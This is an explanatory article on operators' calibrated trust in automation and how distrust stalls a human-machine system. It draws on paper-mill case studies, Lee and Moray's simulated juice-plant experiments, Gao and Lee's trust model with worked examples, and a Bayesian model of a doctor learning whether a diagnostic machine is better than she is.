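# Operator distrust of machine outputs: how it stalls a human-machine system and how calibrated trust is earned

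## What is calibrated trust in a machine?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a machine does the task at hand. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It concerns operators, the people who supervise a machine or decide whether to act on its output. An operator who trusts a machine too little ignores good results or redoes the work by hand, while one who trusts it too much lets its mistakes through. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the effort to calibrate trust back to a model of decision aids that Bonnie Muir published in 1987. The same questions now come up wherever people take advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

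A well-known case of too little trust comes from the paper industry. Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard, studied three pulp and paper mills that had moved from hands-on work to computer control, and described them in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had run these plants largely by their senses. One used to judge how the boiler was running by its sound and the fire by its colour, and many also went by smell. After the change, they were cut off from these cues and had to work from numbers on a screen.

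Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, collects Zuboff's descriptions of what followed. Workers felt they could no longer see or touch their work. They felt vulnerable and out of control, and had "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One asked, "What does that number actually mean?" According to Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a review of the book, operators relied on closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk. Some rejected the automated controllers altogether, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

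The doubt probably had other causes besides the loss of sights and smells. Zuboff also found workers who thought the new responsibility should bring higher wages, and some people responded by ignoring the data. At one mill the doubt did not last, and operators later used the computer to turn their old guesses about process costs into hard figures. But while it lasted, the doubt caused a stall, a state in which people do not act on a machine's output, so the whole system achieves less than it could and does not improve.

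### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most of this research uses Lee and See's definition of trust, from *Trust in automation* (2004). They define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Vulnerability matters because someone with nothing to lose from a spoiled batch of pulp has no need to trust the controller that makes it.

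Reliance is what the operator does, such as switching the machine on, leaving it on or acting on its output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A mill operator may believe that a controller has held the boiler steady for a month, so feel comfortable with it and intend to leave it on tonight. If the shift then gets too busy to set it up, the operator trusts the controller but does not rely on it. Besides workload, the effort of engaging the machine can prevent reliance, as can operators' confidence that they can do the job as well without it.

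Two office cases in Zuboff's (1981) *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* show that people's use of a system may not reflect their trust in it. In the first, a bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its twenty analysts, and six months later none of them had ever used it. The analyst Zuboff quotes objected to letting a machine do an analyst's thinking, and did not complain of wrong answers. In the second, a data analyst in the planning department of a large bank had little or no trust in the system that supplied most of her information. She still used it every day, but she kept parallel records and often redid the calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. Judging by log-ins alone, an observer would have concluded that the credit analysts distrusted their system and that the data analyst was satisfied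 with hers.

Both offices had stalled, but for different reasons, and a more accurate machine would not have helped the credit analysts much. The next section covers how trust and use affect each other over time.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See picture calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the operator's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. If a controller keeps a boiler within limits on 95 shifts out of 100, an operator who expects about 95 good shifts has calibrated trust in it. An operator who expects 60 distrusts it, and one who expects it never to fail overtrusts it.

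The idea that calibrated trust matches a machine's capability is slightly too simple, because capability is a rate of success at some task, trust is an attitude, and the two have no common unit. To show that they match, a researcher must either ask operators how often they think the machine is right or infer trust from how the operators act.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a mill has five controllers, the worst of which is right half the time and the best nearly always. An operator with good resolution trusts the best controller much more than the worst. An operator with poor resolution trusts all five about equally, at a middling level that may be correct on average but wrong for each controller.

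Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. Trust has what Lee and See call functional specificity when an operator leaves a controller alone in steady running but takes over at start-up because the controller handles start-up badly. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes over time with the machine's condition. For example, the operator takes over because a sensor has fouled, and hands control back once someone has cleaned it.

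Calibrated trust is different from caution. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is one result under one condition, and it surprised researchers, but it fits a finding that people inclined to trust others are often better at predicting who deserves trust.

### What trust rests on

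An operator can trust a machine on three grounds, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A machine has no intentions of its own, so trusting its purpose means trusting its designers.

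Zuboff's mill workers described all three grounds in their own terms, as trial and error, understanding, and a leap of faith. Lee and See conclude that the grounds are different kinds of evidence, and that an operator can start from any of them and infer the others. Muir had expected operators to go through them in roughly that order, but in a later experiment that she ran with Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, before they had any record of its performance.

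Trust that rests on one ground tends to be lost more easily than trust that rests on several. This may help explain why the mill workers distrusted the numbers on their screens. The worker who asked what a number meant was asking about process. Without an answer, a good record on the screen was worth little, because the record also consisted of numbers. Workers in dispute with their managers over pay also had little reason to make the leap of faith.

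### Misuse, disuse and the four-cell table

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) named the two opposite failures misuse and disuse, which are now the usual terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and the paper names false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See use the paper mills as an example of disuse and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without proper regard for the people left to do the rest of it. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator who rejects a machine is not always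 at fault.

Misuse and disuse describe an operator's overall pattern of work. Researchers measure them by counting two kinds of error on single outputs. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output, and over-reliance is accepting a wrong one. If a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the operator accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, the operator has made 30 errors of under-reliance and 5 of over-reliance.

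| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 60 | 5 (over-reliance) | 65 |
| Operator rejects | 30 (under-reliance) | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The operator rejected 30 of the 90 good answers, an under-reliance rate of 33%, and accepted 5 of the 10 bad ones, an over-reliance rate of 50%. This operator is therefore too doubtful of good answers and too trusting of bad ones. Of the 35 answers the operator rejected, 30 were good. Of the 65 accepted, 60 were good, or 92%, which is hardly better than the 90% the operator would get by accepting everything.

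If these are yes-or-no questions, rejecting a right answer means giving a wrong one. The operator is then correct in 65 cases (60 good answers accepted and 5 bad ones rejected), while a colleague who accepted every output would be correct in 90. If rejection means redoing the work, the operator may still reach the right answer, and part of the loss is time. Frequent rejection may be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection, though it would be better done by an operator who catches more than half of the errors.

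The overall acceptance rate, 65%, would not on its own show how much the first operator under-relied or over-relied on the machine. A second operator could reach the same rate by accepting 65 right answers and no wrong ones, which gives under-reliance of 28% and no over-reliance. A third could also reach it by accepting 55 right answers and all 10 wrong ones, which gives under-reliance of 39% and over-reliance of 100%.

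An operator's trust can look calibrated because the rate of accepted answers equals the machine's reliability, even if the operator can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a machine gets 90 out of 100 answers right and the operator accepts 90 at random, the operator will on average accept 81 of the right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

Over-reliance is also hard to measure in practice. The rate here is based on only ten cases, so one more accepted mistake would raise it by ten percentage points. A more reliable machine fails less often, so it takes longer to find out whether its operators would notice a failure.

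### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers mostly measure trust with rating scales that people fill in after using a system. They measure reliance by observing what people accept, reject or change. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice that used behavioural measures, and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person can rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right, or can distrust a system but have to use it, like Zuboff's data analyst.

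Older studies suggest the same. Lee and See report an experiment in which people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as a relation between reliability and reliance, while John Lee and Neville Moray defined it that same year as a relation between capability and trust. Researchers have since used the word both ways, which explains some of their disagreements.

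Behavioural measures also have weaknesses. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. As the three operators above suggest, neither figure is informative unless the experiment also records whether the AI was right. The four-cell table does record that, but it cannot distinguish an operator who follows the machine from one who had already reached the same answer.

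The usual remedy, used in 20 of the 22 experiments, is a two-step procedure in which people answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. This allows two better measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people changed to the right answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

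Suppose the first operator works through the same 100 yes-or-no cases under this procedure. On the 90 cases where the machine is right, the operator's initial answer is right in 54 and wrong in 36. If the operator keeps all 54 right answers and still ends with 60 acceptances, only 6 of the 36 mistakes were corrected. Relative AI reliance is therefore 17%, much lower than the 67% acceptance rate. On the 10 cases where the machine is wrong, suppose the operator starts with 5 right answers and keeps them all. Relative self-reliance is then 100%. The table counts the other 5 answers as over-reliance, but they were the operator's own initial mistakes, which happened to match the machine's.

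Most of this evidence comes from people unlike the mill workers. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, many of them paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. If vulnerability is part of trust, a participant who loses nothing by a wrong answer may not represent someone responsible for a boiler. Raees and Papangelis also note that the measures suit tasks with one correct answer. Generative AI, which writes text or code, often produces work that is partly right, and there is no settled way yet to fill in the four cells for such work.

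### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

Calibrated trust is a property of the operator, and it is easy to confuse with the calibration of a machine's confidence. Many machines attach a probability to their outputs. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct, so about 70 in 100 answers marked 70% should be correct. Engineers can test this without an operator.

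Calibrated trust and calibrated machine confidence can each exist without the other. A weather model may give perfectly calibrated probabilities to a forecaster who never looks at them. An operator can also have well-calibrated trust in a machine whose confidence is poorly calibrated. If the machine marks nearly everything 99% but is right 80% of the time, an operator who has worked with it for a year may have learned to read 99% as 80%.

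## How does doubt feed on itself until a machine goes unused?

An operator needs months of working with a machine to learn to read its 99% as 80%. If the operator switches it off in the first week, they have nothing more to learn from, and they keep their first opinion whether or not it was right.

Lee and See describe this as a closed loop. An operator who distrusts a machine is unlikely to use it, and so sees little of what it can do. Because trust grows mainly from watching a machine perform, the operator's trust stays low, and the operator keeps working by hand. If engineers improve the machine, the operator has no way of noticing. The credit analysts at Zuboff's bank are an extreme case, since they had no experience of their own that could have changed their minds.

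Trust also builds on itself. An operator who uses a good machine mostly sees it succeed, so they trust it more and use it more. People watch a machine less closely once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing even if the machine makes an occasional mistake.

Because both loops magnify whatever they start with, a small difference between two operators can become a large one. Suppose two people on the same shift think almost equally well of a new controller, but only one is willing to try it. That operator sees it work, trusts it more and ends up leaving it on all the time, while the other never sees it work and ends up on full manual control. Lee and See suggest that this may be why people differ so much in how far they trust the same automation.

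How firmly an operator gets stuck in distrust depends on what the machine does. People can generally observe a machine that gathers information even while they ignore what it reports, but they can observe a machine that carries out actions only by letting it act. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) gives an example of each. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it.

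### Experiments in a simulated juice plant

Much of the evidence for the loop comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray had people run in the early 1990s. The plant had three controllers that could work automatically or by hand. In a later version, the operator set the juice flow, the steam flow and the heater, and tried to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it. Such a simulation keeps the main features of a real plant and lets researchers introduce faults when they choose.

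*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes the first experiment. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Their ratings depended on whether there was a fault and on how efficiently the plant turned input into output. When a fault occurred, trust fell gradually over several trials, and it took time to recover after the fault had gone.

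Lee and Moray captured this inertia in an equation for trust after trial t:

T(t) = φ1 T(t−1) + A1 [P(t) + φ2 P(t−1)] + A2 [F(t) + φ3 F(t−1)] + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F is the fault and a is random variation. A1 and A2 are the weights given to performance and to faults, and the three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. Gao and Lee later took from this work a carry-over of one half for trust. Ignoring the other terms, if a fault lowered trust by four points, trust would still be two points lower after one more trial, one point lower after two and half a point lower after three.

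The equation includes only one previous trial. According to Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, Lee and Moray's software also tested the two trials before that, but including them did not improve the fit. Older events still matter because they affected trust on the previous trial. But if the effect of a fault halves with every trial, inertia alone should not keep anyone away from a repaired machine for long.

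Yet in the 1992 experiment, trust did not fully return to its earlier level when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see what the automation was doing. They also write that trust falls and then recovers after a temporary failure, but with a permanent one it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because people can correct for a constant error.

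*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) cites several later studies in which trust recovered fully. In one of them, people used a self-driving car that signaled them to take over when it failed. Their trust dipped just after such a signal, then continued to rise as they experienced more driving without errors. The loop would lead us to expect this recovery, because these drivers kept using the automation and could see it work again.

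### Self-confidence and the habit of manual control

When deciding whether to use a machine, people weigh their trust in it against their confidence in their own ability. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the simulated plant in which operators rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control. Operators tended to work by hand when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and to use the automation when the reverse was true.

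In the second experiment, a time-series model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each controller. Besides trust, the model included self-confidence, earlier use of the automation, and each person's constant bias towards automatic or manual control, so these figures do not measure the effect of trust alone. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

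Other studies that Lee and See review support the same conclusion. When a car's navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew well lost more trust in it, and relied on it less, than drivers in an unfamiliar city. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. An operator with this bias could reject a somewhat better machine even if they knew accurately how good it was.

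People may also stick with manual control when it is clearly going wrong. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined the lead-up to severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command, so effort does not explain this.

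Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments in a similar plant and found that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, preferring to do the job by hand. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to independent components. A fault in one controller therefore need not lead people to abandon the rest.

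Muir and Moray also found that people monitored automation more when they trusted it less, as did John Lee in his fourth experiment. This can be reconciled with the loop, in which distrust leads people to see less of the machine, if doubt works in stages. A mildly doubtful operator leaves the machine on and watches it closely, which is a good way to find out whether the doubt is justified. The evidence stops coming in only when doubt is strong enough to make the operator turn the machine off.

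How far these findings generalise is uncertain. Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with a newly programmed plant and 12 students, and later with engineering students. She found that faults had fairly small effects on trust, and she could not reproduce their finding that early trust rests mainly on faith; dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

### Gao and Lee's model

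Gao and Lee modeled the loop mathematically by adapting decision field theory, in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. At each step of the model, the operator's beliefs about the machine and about manual control feed into trust and self-confidence, which determine whether the operator switches between the two. That choice then affects what the operator sees next.

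The model begins with belief, the operator's estimate of how capable the machine is. C is the machine's true capability and B is the operator's belief about it. If the operator can see how well the machine is doing, belief moves part of the way towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b1) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

If the operator cannot see this, belief moves back towards the initial belief, B(0):

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b0) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

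Both b1 and b0 are at least 1. The parameter b1 describes how clearly the display conveys the machine's capability. When b1 is 1, the operator's belief immediately matches the true value, and when it is 100, the operator can barely sense a gradual change. The parameter b0 determines how strongly people return to their first opinion when they have no new information. When b0 is 1, they return to it at once, and when it is large, they mostly keep their latest opinion.

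Trust then follows belief with a delay:

T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + random variation

The value of s lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller s means more inertia. Self-confidence follows the same equation, using the operator's belief about their own manual ability. Operators may be able to see their manual performance only while working by hand, just as they may see the machine's performance only while using it.

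Finally, the model subtracts self-confidence from trust. An operator on manual control switches to automatic when the difference rises above a threshold, θ, and an operator on automatic control switches to manual when it falls below −θ. Between those thresholds, operators stay in their current mode, so two operators with identical trust and self-confidence may be using different modes because they started in different ones.

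### A worked example

Suppose a machine has a capability of 0.9, and its operator has a manual capability and self-confidence of 0.7. The operator starts on manual control, with belief and trust in the machine both at 0.5. Both 1/b1 and s are 0.5, the threshold is 0.1, and there is no random variation. If the operator can see the machine's performance, belief rises to 0.7 at the first step, halfway from 0.5 to 0.9. Trust then rises to 0.6, halfway from 0.5 to 0.7.

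| Step | Belief (visible) | Trust (visible) | Trust minus self-confidence (visible) | Trust (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | −0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

By the third step, the operator trusts the machine more than manual control but has not crossed the threshold. The operator switches at the fourth step, and trust keeps rising towards 0.9. If the machine's performance is hidden while it is unused, the operator's belief does not change, because the current and initial beliefs are both 0.5. Trust stays at 0.5 and the operator never switches. If capability means the share of jobs done properly, this results in 20 fewer good results in every 100 for as long as the operator stays in the job.

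With the same numbers, a small difference in initial trust can determine whether an operator ever uses the machine. Suppose the machine's performance is hidden during manual control, and one operator starts with belief and trust both at 0.81 while another starts with both at 0.79. The first operator's trust is 0.11 above self-confidence, just over the threshold for switching, so that operator switches to the machine, sees how well it performs, and comes to trust it at nearly 0.9. The second operator's trust is only 0.09 above self-confidence, so that operator stays on manual control permanently. If the machine's performance had been visible, the second operator would have switched one step later.

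An operator's initial belief also matters after a failure. Suppose an operator began with a belief of 0.9, but repeated faults reduced belief and trust to 0.4, and the operator took over by hand. Engineers then restore the machine to 0.9. If its performance is visible, the operator switches back after four steps. If it is hidden, belief drifts back towards the initial 0.9, but this takes about 80 steps when b0 is 50, the value Gao and Lee used. An operator whose initial belief was 0.5 would never switch back. In the model, doubt can therefore fade without new evidence, but only in people who thought well of the machine to begin with.

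### How well does the model fit?

Gao and Lee tested their model on an experiment that Katrina See ran with 24 people and a version of the juice plant. Faults in either automatic or manual control grew larger from one four-minute trial to the next. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The researchers simulated 100 operators over 28 trials, and the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

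The researchers chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the figures do not show how well it would predict a new experiment. People nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode, and the model could reproduce this only with a suitable threshold. In the condition where the fit was otherwise 79%, it fell to 6% without a threshold and to 4% when the threshold was too high. Removing the inertia in the trust equation, by setting s to 1, reduced the fit only to 77%. The experiment therefore supports a switching threshold much more than slow-moving trust, although the threshold and the gradual change in belief also create some delay.

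The experiment was also a poor test of the part of the model that matters most for disuse. Every trial began in automatic mode, so even people who preferred manual control saw the automation each time. Gao and Lee therefore treated its performance as always visible. Changing b0, which governs what happens when information is hidden, improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three.

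In a separate simulation, Gao and Lee tested what happens when operators can't see how a machine performs while they work by hand. Simulated operators behaved the same way whether or not they could see this, until the machine recovered from its faults. After that, those who could see its performance returned to it sooner. They suggest that this could explain why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, where the automation controlled a pump, although people in two other studies went back to automation promptly after it recovered. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same machine and the same faults, and let only one group see how the machine performs while they work by hand.

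### Machines that start badly and improve

If first opinions last, people should be slow to trust a machine that performs badly at first, even after it improves. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis of drivers' reactions to imperfect traffic information. Trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved. Drivers who first used an unreliable system also relied on it less after it got better.

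In more recent experiments at Dalhousie University in Canada, the effect looks more persistent than the model would predict. The university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab describes one in which an automated aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Participants had to choose between two answers, so at the start the aid was no better than a coin toss and they were right to distrust it. But their trust fell throughout the experiment, even once the aid was always right.

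The lab suggests that participants learned early that the aid's advice was not worth considering, and then stopped checking it. They could always see what the aid recommended, but nobody told them whether it was correct, so in Gao and Lee's terms they could see the machine's output but not its capability. Seeing a machine's answers may hardly help an operator who cannot judge them.

Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this explanation in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* by showing 80 participants the right answer after every trial. Each person decided whether an image contained more orange or more blue, with help from an aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, so it averaged 75% for both. The group whose aid started at 100% trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust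 followed the changes in reliability.

This is hard to reconcile with Gao and Lee's model, in which seeing the right answer after each trial should move belief towards the aid's true capability, and trust should follow. A very high value of b1 could reproduce the result, but b1 is supposed to measure how clearly information reaches the operator, and the information here was about as clear as it could be. Feedback did prevent the fall in trust seen in the earlier experiment, but Holland and Neyedli conclude that feedback alone does not seem to be enough to calibrate trust.

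People's use of a machine may not always follow their trust in it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants answered both before and after seeing the recommendation of an aid that improved or got worse over time. Trust ratings did not differ between the improving and declining aids, and did not change much over time. Yet people became somewhat more likely to switch to the aid's answer as it improved, and somewhat less likely as it got worse. The difference between the groups was statistically clear, although neither trend was clear on its own.

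Participants may have noticed changes in the aid that did not show up in their ratings. A simpler explanation is that a better aid disagrees with people mostly when they are wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. They might then switch more often without having learned anything about the aid. Holland and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

These experiments are a limited test of the loop. The participants were online workers doing a colour task with a small payment at stake, and they rated their trust on a single sliding scale. They could disagree with the aid but could not turn it off, so they kept seeing its advice however little they trusted it. The trap Lee and See describe can occur only if people can stop seeing what the machine does.

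### What the model leaves out

Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number is a crude way to describe what a machine or a person can do. They measured capability by the presence of faults, which would not suit a system whose performance depends heavily on its surroundings. Many systems also do not offer a simple choice between automatic and manual control. The model has one operator and one machine, but in a real workplace people hear from colleagues how well a machine is doing, which may change their trust in it before they have used it.

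In the model, belief also rises and falls at the same rate. Lee and See report that trust depends more on a machine's worst behaviour, and Muir and Moray's operators lost trust over errors that did not harm the plant's output. If bad results count for more than good ones, doubt should form faster and last longer than in the worked example. The model also does not separately represent whether a fault is predictable.

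The simulation also omits curiosity. Lee and See mention that operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. In the hidden case, a short trial could give the operator the missing evidence, but the simulated operator never tries one because it switches to the automation only when trust already exceeds self-confidence by enough.

An operator can get stuck even without psychological inertia. Setting s and b1 to 1 in the worked example makes trust respond immediately to whatever the operator sees. The operator with the visible machine then switches at the first step, but the operator with the hidden machine still never switches. This raises the question of whether even a perfectly rational supervisor could make the same mistake.

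## Can a careful supervisor fail to learn that the machine is better?

A supervisor with no dislike of machines can still fail to learn that one is better than she is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to show how. In the model, a machine recommends whether each patient needs a biopsy, and a doctor makes the final decision. She finds out whether the patient was ill, and so whether the machine was right, only if she does the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

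In the ESMT Berlin press release *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), de Véricourt says that mistrust "may not be the sole reason" professionals overrule a good machine, though observers often blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The doctor in the model follows whichever opinion she thinks is more accurate and changes her mind when she sees evidence.

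### The model

Each patient is either ill or healthy. The doctor and the machine each judge which, and both make mistakes. The doctor knows how common the disease is and how accurate she is. She also knows that the machine is one of two types, one more accurate than she is and one less. She knows how accurate each type is, but not which type she has. In the model, the machine never changes and its mistakes are independent of the doctor's, so a patient misdiagnosed by one is no more likely to be misdiagnosed by the other.

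She orders a biopsy if the chance of disease, given both opinions, reaches a fixed threshold. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

Her belief b is the probability she gives to having the better machine. After a biopsy, she updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

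b(t)/(1 − b(t)) = b(t−1)/(1 − b(t−1)) × P(machine's answer | patient's condition, better machine) / P(machine's answer | patient's condition, worse machine)

The left side is her new odds that the machine is the better one. Without a biopsy, she leaves her belief as it was.

Suppose the doctor diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, whether they are ill or healthy. The better machine gets 90% right and the worse one 70%. Twenty patients in 100 are ill, and she does a biopsy if the chance of disease is at least 20%. With these numbers, she follows the machine when b, her probability that it is the better one, is above 50%, and her own judgement when b is below 50%. Each time she sees the machine get a patient right, she multiplies her odds that it is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each time she sees it make a mistake, she divides them by three.

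Here is an invented run of five patients, starting from a belief of 60%.

| Patient | Doctor's opinion | Machine's opinion | Biopsy? | Truth | Doctor's belief | Belief if she knew every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | Ill | Yes | Healthy | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | Healthy | Ill | No | Ill | 33% | 39% |
| 3 | Ill | Healthy | Yes | Healthy | 39% | 45% |
| 4 | Healthy | Healthy | No | Healthy | 39% | 52% |
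| 5 | Healthy | Ill | No | Ill | 39% | 58% |

The doctor trusts the machine on the first patient, and its alarm turns out to be false. She then overrules it on the second patient, who is ill. She does no biopsy, so she never gets the result that would have counted in the machine's favour. By the end, the machine has been right about four patients out of five, but she has seen it be right once and wrong once. Had she known every result, her belief that the machine is better would have passed 50% before the fifth patient arrived, and she would have followed the machine and found the disease.

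### When she learns and when she hesitates for ever

Overruling the machine harms her learning less in the long run than this example suggests. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who always follows her own judgement, and only tracks whether the machine was right, will eventually learn which type it is. In the example, she does biopsies on 32 of every 100 patients, and half of those 32 are ill. If the machine is the better type, she sees it get about 29 of them right and 3 wrong, which raises her odds that it is the better type about fortyfold.

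A doctor who always follows the better machine may never learn that it is better. She does biopsies only on the patients it flags, and in every 100 patients it flags 18 who are ill and 8 who are healthy. Each ill patient she finds multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by 1.29, and each healthy patient divides them by three. After 100 patients, her odds have fallen about seventyfold, and she becomes sure that it is the worse one. The machine also correctly clears 72 healthy patients, but she does no biopsies on them, so she gives it no credit for them.

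The doctor in the full model alternates between these two policies, and her belief about the machine never settles. When she trusts the machine, she follows it, sees too many of its false alarms, and loses trust. She then uses her own judgement, sees a fairer sample of the machine's answers, and regains trust. In the example, these losses and gains balance when she follows the machine for about 47 of every 100 patients. At that rate, she makes about 15 mistakes per 100 patients, compared with 10 if she always followed it and 20 if she never did.

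This endless hesitation happens when the machine is better and the disease is rare enough. The critical rate is the value of p that solves

p × αB × ln(αB/αW) + (1 − p) × (1 − βB) × ln[(1 − βB)/(1 − βW)] = 0

Here p is the share of patients who are ill, α is the share of ill patients a machine flags, and β is the share of healthy patients it clears. B and W stand for the better and worse machines. The first term credits the machine for the disease it finds, and the second penalizes it for false alarms. In the example, the critical rate is about 33%.

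If the disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake and adopt a worse machine. Suppose 70 patients in 100 are ill, and she acts when the chance of disease is at least 70%. If she follows the worse machine, she sees it correctly flag 49 ill patients and wrongly flag 9 healthy ones. She doesn't see that it misses the other 21 ill patients, because she does no biopsies on them. Her belief that the machine is better than she is therefore tends to rise, and she may end up certain of it. The result depends partly on luck, because if a few early mistakes push her belief below 50%, she goes back to her own judgement and will probably find out the truth.

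If the threshold for a biopsy always equals the disease rate, the example works out as follows.

| Share of patients who are ill | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | She hesitates for ever | She learns the truth |
| Between 33% and 65% | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Above 65% | She learns the truth | She may settle on either belief |

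In the table, she never settles on the belief that a better machine is worse. She does so only if she is biased against it, and only some biases are enough. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that these long-run patterns don't change if she gives her own opinion extra weight, within limits, when she decides on a biopsy. Giving too much weight to the machine's mistakes when she updates her belief is more serious. If the disease rate is 20% and she divides her odds by ten after each mistake, when she should divide them by three, she ends up rejecting the better machine for good.

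A milder bias of this sort can help the doctor. If 70% of patients are ill and she divides her odds by five after each mistake she sees, she will learn the truth about either machine, because her harshness makes up for the missed cases she never sees.

### How rational is this doctor?

The doctor is careful, but she does not use all her evidence. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would always learn the truth if she also updated her belief on patients who had no biopsy. In the example with a 20% disease rate, she and the better machine would agree that a patient is healthy 58 times in 100, but she and the worse machine only 46 times. How often they agree is evidence about the machine, even if nobody checks the patients. In this example, giving that evidence about a third of its proper weight would be enough for her to learn the truth.

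So in this model a perfectly rational doctor would not get stuck, but I don't think it is foolish to count only confirmed results. To learn from agreement, she has to know all the accuracy figures and be right that her mistakes are independent of the machine's. If both read the same scan, they may well miss the same tumours. They would then often agree because they make the same mistakes, and she could take this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

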